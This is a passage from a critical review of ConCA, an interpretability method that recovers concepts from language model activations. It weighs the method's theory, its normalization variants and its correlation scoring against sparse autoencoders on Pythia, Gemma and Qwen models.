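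The result requires the leftover term to vanish. To ensure this, Liu and colleagues assume that different next tokens imply nearly the same distribution of concepts, so that p(z|y₁) and p(z|y₀) are close. But the lemma they use bounds the sum above, which they want to keep, while the leftover term involves a different probability, p(z|x,y). Taken literally, their conditions make that sum vanish too. More simply, if every next token implied almost the same concepts, knowing the concepts would barely help predict the next token. The theorem is therefore better treated as a motivation for ConCA than as a guarantee.

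### Sparsity instead of independence

ConCA lets concepts depend on each other in any way, so it can't use independence to find the sources. It assumes instead that only a few concept values are likely in any given text. (Another approach, by Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, lets concepts influence one another and requires only the remaining noise to be independent.)

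An SAE feature is off when its value is zero, but a log-probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present, because the logarithm of one is zero. ConCA therefore exponentiates the log-probabilities and applies its sparsity penalty to the resulting probabilities. Its decoder is linear, and its encoder has no threshold and is linear except for a normalization step.

Exponentials can become huge and make training unstable, so Liu and colleagues replaced them with a smoother function (SoftPlus, ELU or SELU). Combining these three functions with four methods against overfitting (LayerNorm, GroupNorm, BatchNorm and Dropout) gives the 12 variants, each with 32,768 features. They trained the variants on the last layer of each model, using 200 million tokens from the Pile.

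This design doesn't guarantee that the features are log-probabilities. The outputs can be positive, which a log-probability never is, and the probabilities of alternatives such as past and present tense don't have to add up to one. Sparsity also might not identify the right concepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recovering each concept uniquely remains an open problem.

### ConCA against sparse autoencoders

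To test ConCA, Liu and colleagues used 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepted" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sides and treated its output as an estimate of the log-probability. They then matched each concept to a different feature so as to maximize the total correlation between features and classifier outputs.

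On Pythia-70M, all the variants except those with BatchNorm had average correlations between about 0.72 and 0.74. Three variants, all with SoftPlus, went on to the main comparison with three kinds of SAE:

| Model | LayerNorm | GroupNorm | BatchNorm | P-annealing SAE | TopK SAE | Batch TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
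| Pythia-2.8B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The LayerNorm and GroupNorm variants beat every SAE on all five models, while BatchNorm only roughly ties with the best SAE. Liu and colleagues attribute this advantage to their theory, especially to penalizing probabilities. But changing the strength of the penalty or the activation function had little effect on the correlation, although two of the functions, ELU and SELU, approach a negative constant rather than zero for very unlikely concepts. If the penalty is an ordinary sum of absolute values, it doesn't favor low probabilities when either function is used. In a separate test that kept the values within a safe range, the true exponential scored 0.70 to 0.71, slightly below SoftPlus. The normalization may therefore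 matter more than the theory, and an SAE with LayerNorm would be a useful control.

The scoring may also disadvantage SAEs. Liu and colleagues describe taking the exponential of every feature, including SAE features, before computing correlations. This turns values of 5 and 10 into about 148 and 22,000, so a few large values can dominate the result. SAE features have no upper limit, whereas normalization keeps most ConCA features in a moderate range. The classifier's output is on a logarithmic scale, so comparing it with the features directly would make more sense.

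ConCA also gives every feature a value for every token, while a TopK SAE sets all but 32 features to zero for each token. This gives ConCA more opportunities to match the classifier's output by chance. Among 32,768 unrelated features with normally distributed values, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with that output over 100 words. The real scores are well above this, but chance matches could explain part of the gap between the methods.

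The same difference affects reconstruction. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10,000 activations from Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, ConCA preserved the model's top prediction more often than the SAEs did. But ConCA can use all its features at once, so it should reconstruct activations better than SAEs limited to 32 features.

The results on practical tasks were less clear. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the features for 113 datasets, using 4 to 128 examples. ConCA often scored higher than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better than the SAEs on nearly all of eight further datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

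Liu and colleagues did not compare ConCA with ICA, the most obvious baseline for a method that assumes linear mixing. ICA could find at most 512 components in Pythia-70M, but that is more than enough for 27 concepts. A comparison would show whether sparsity and a larger dictionary recover these concepts better than ICA does.
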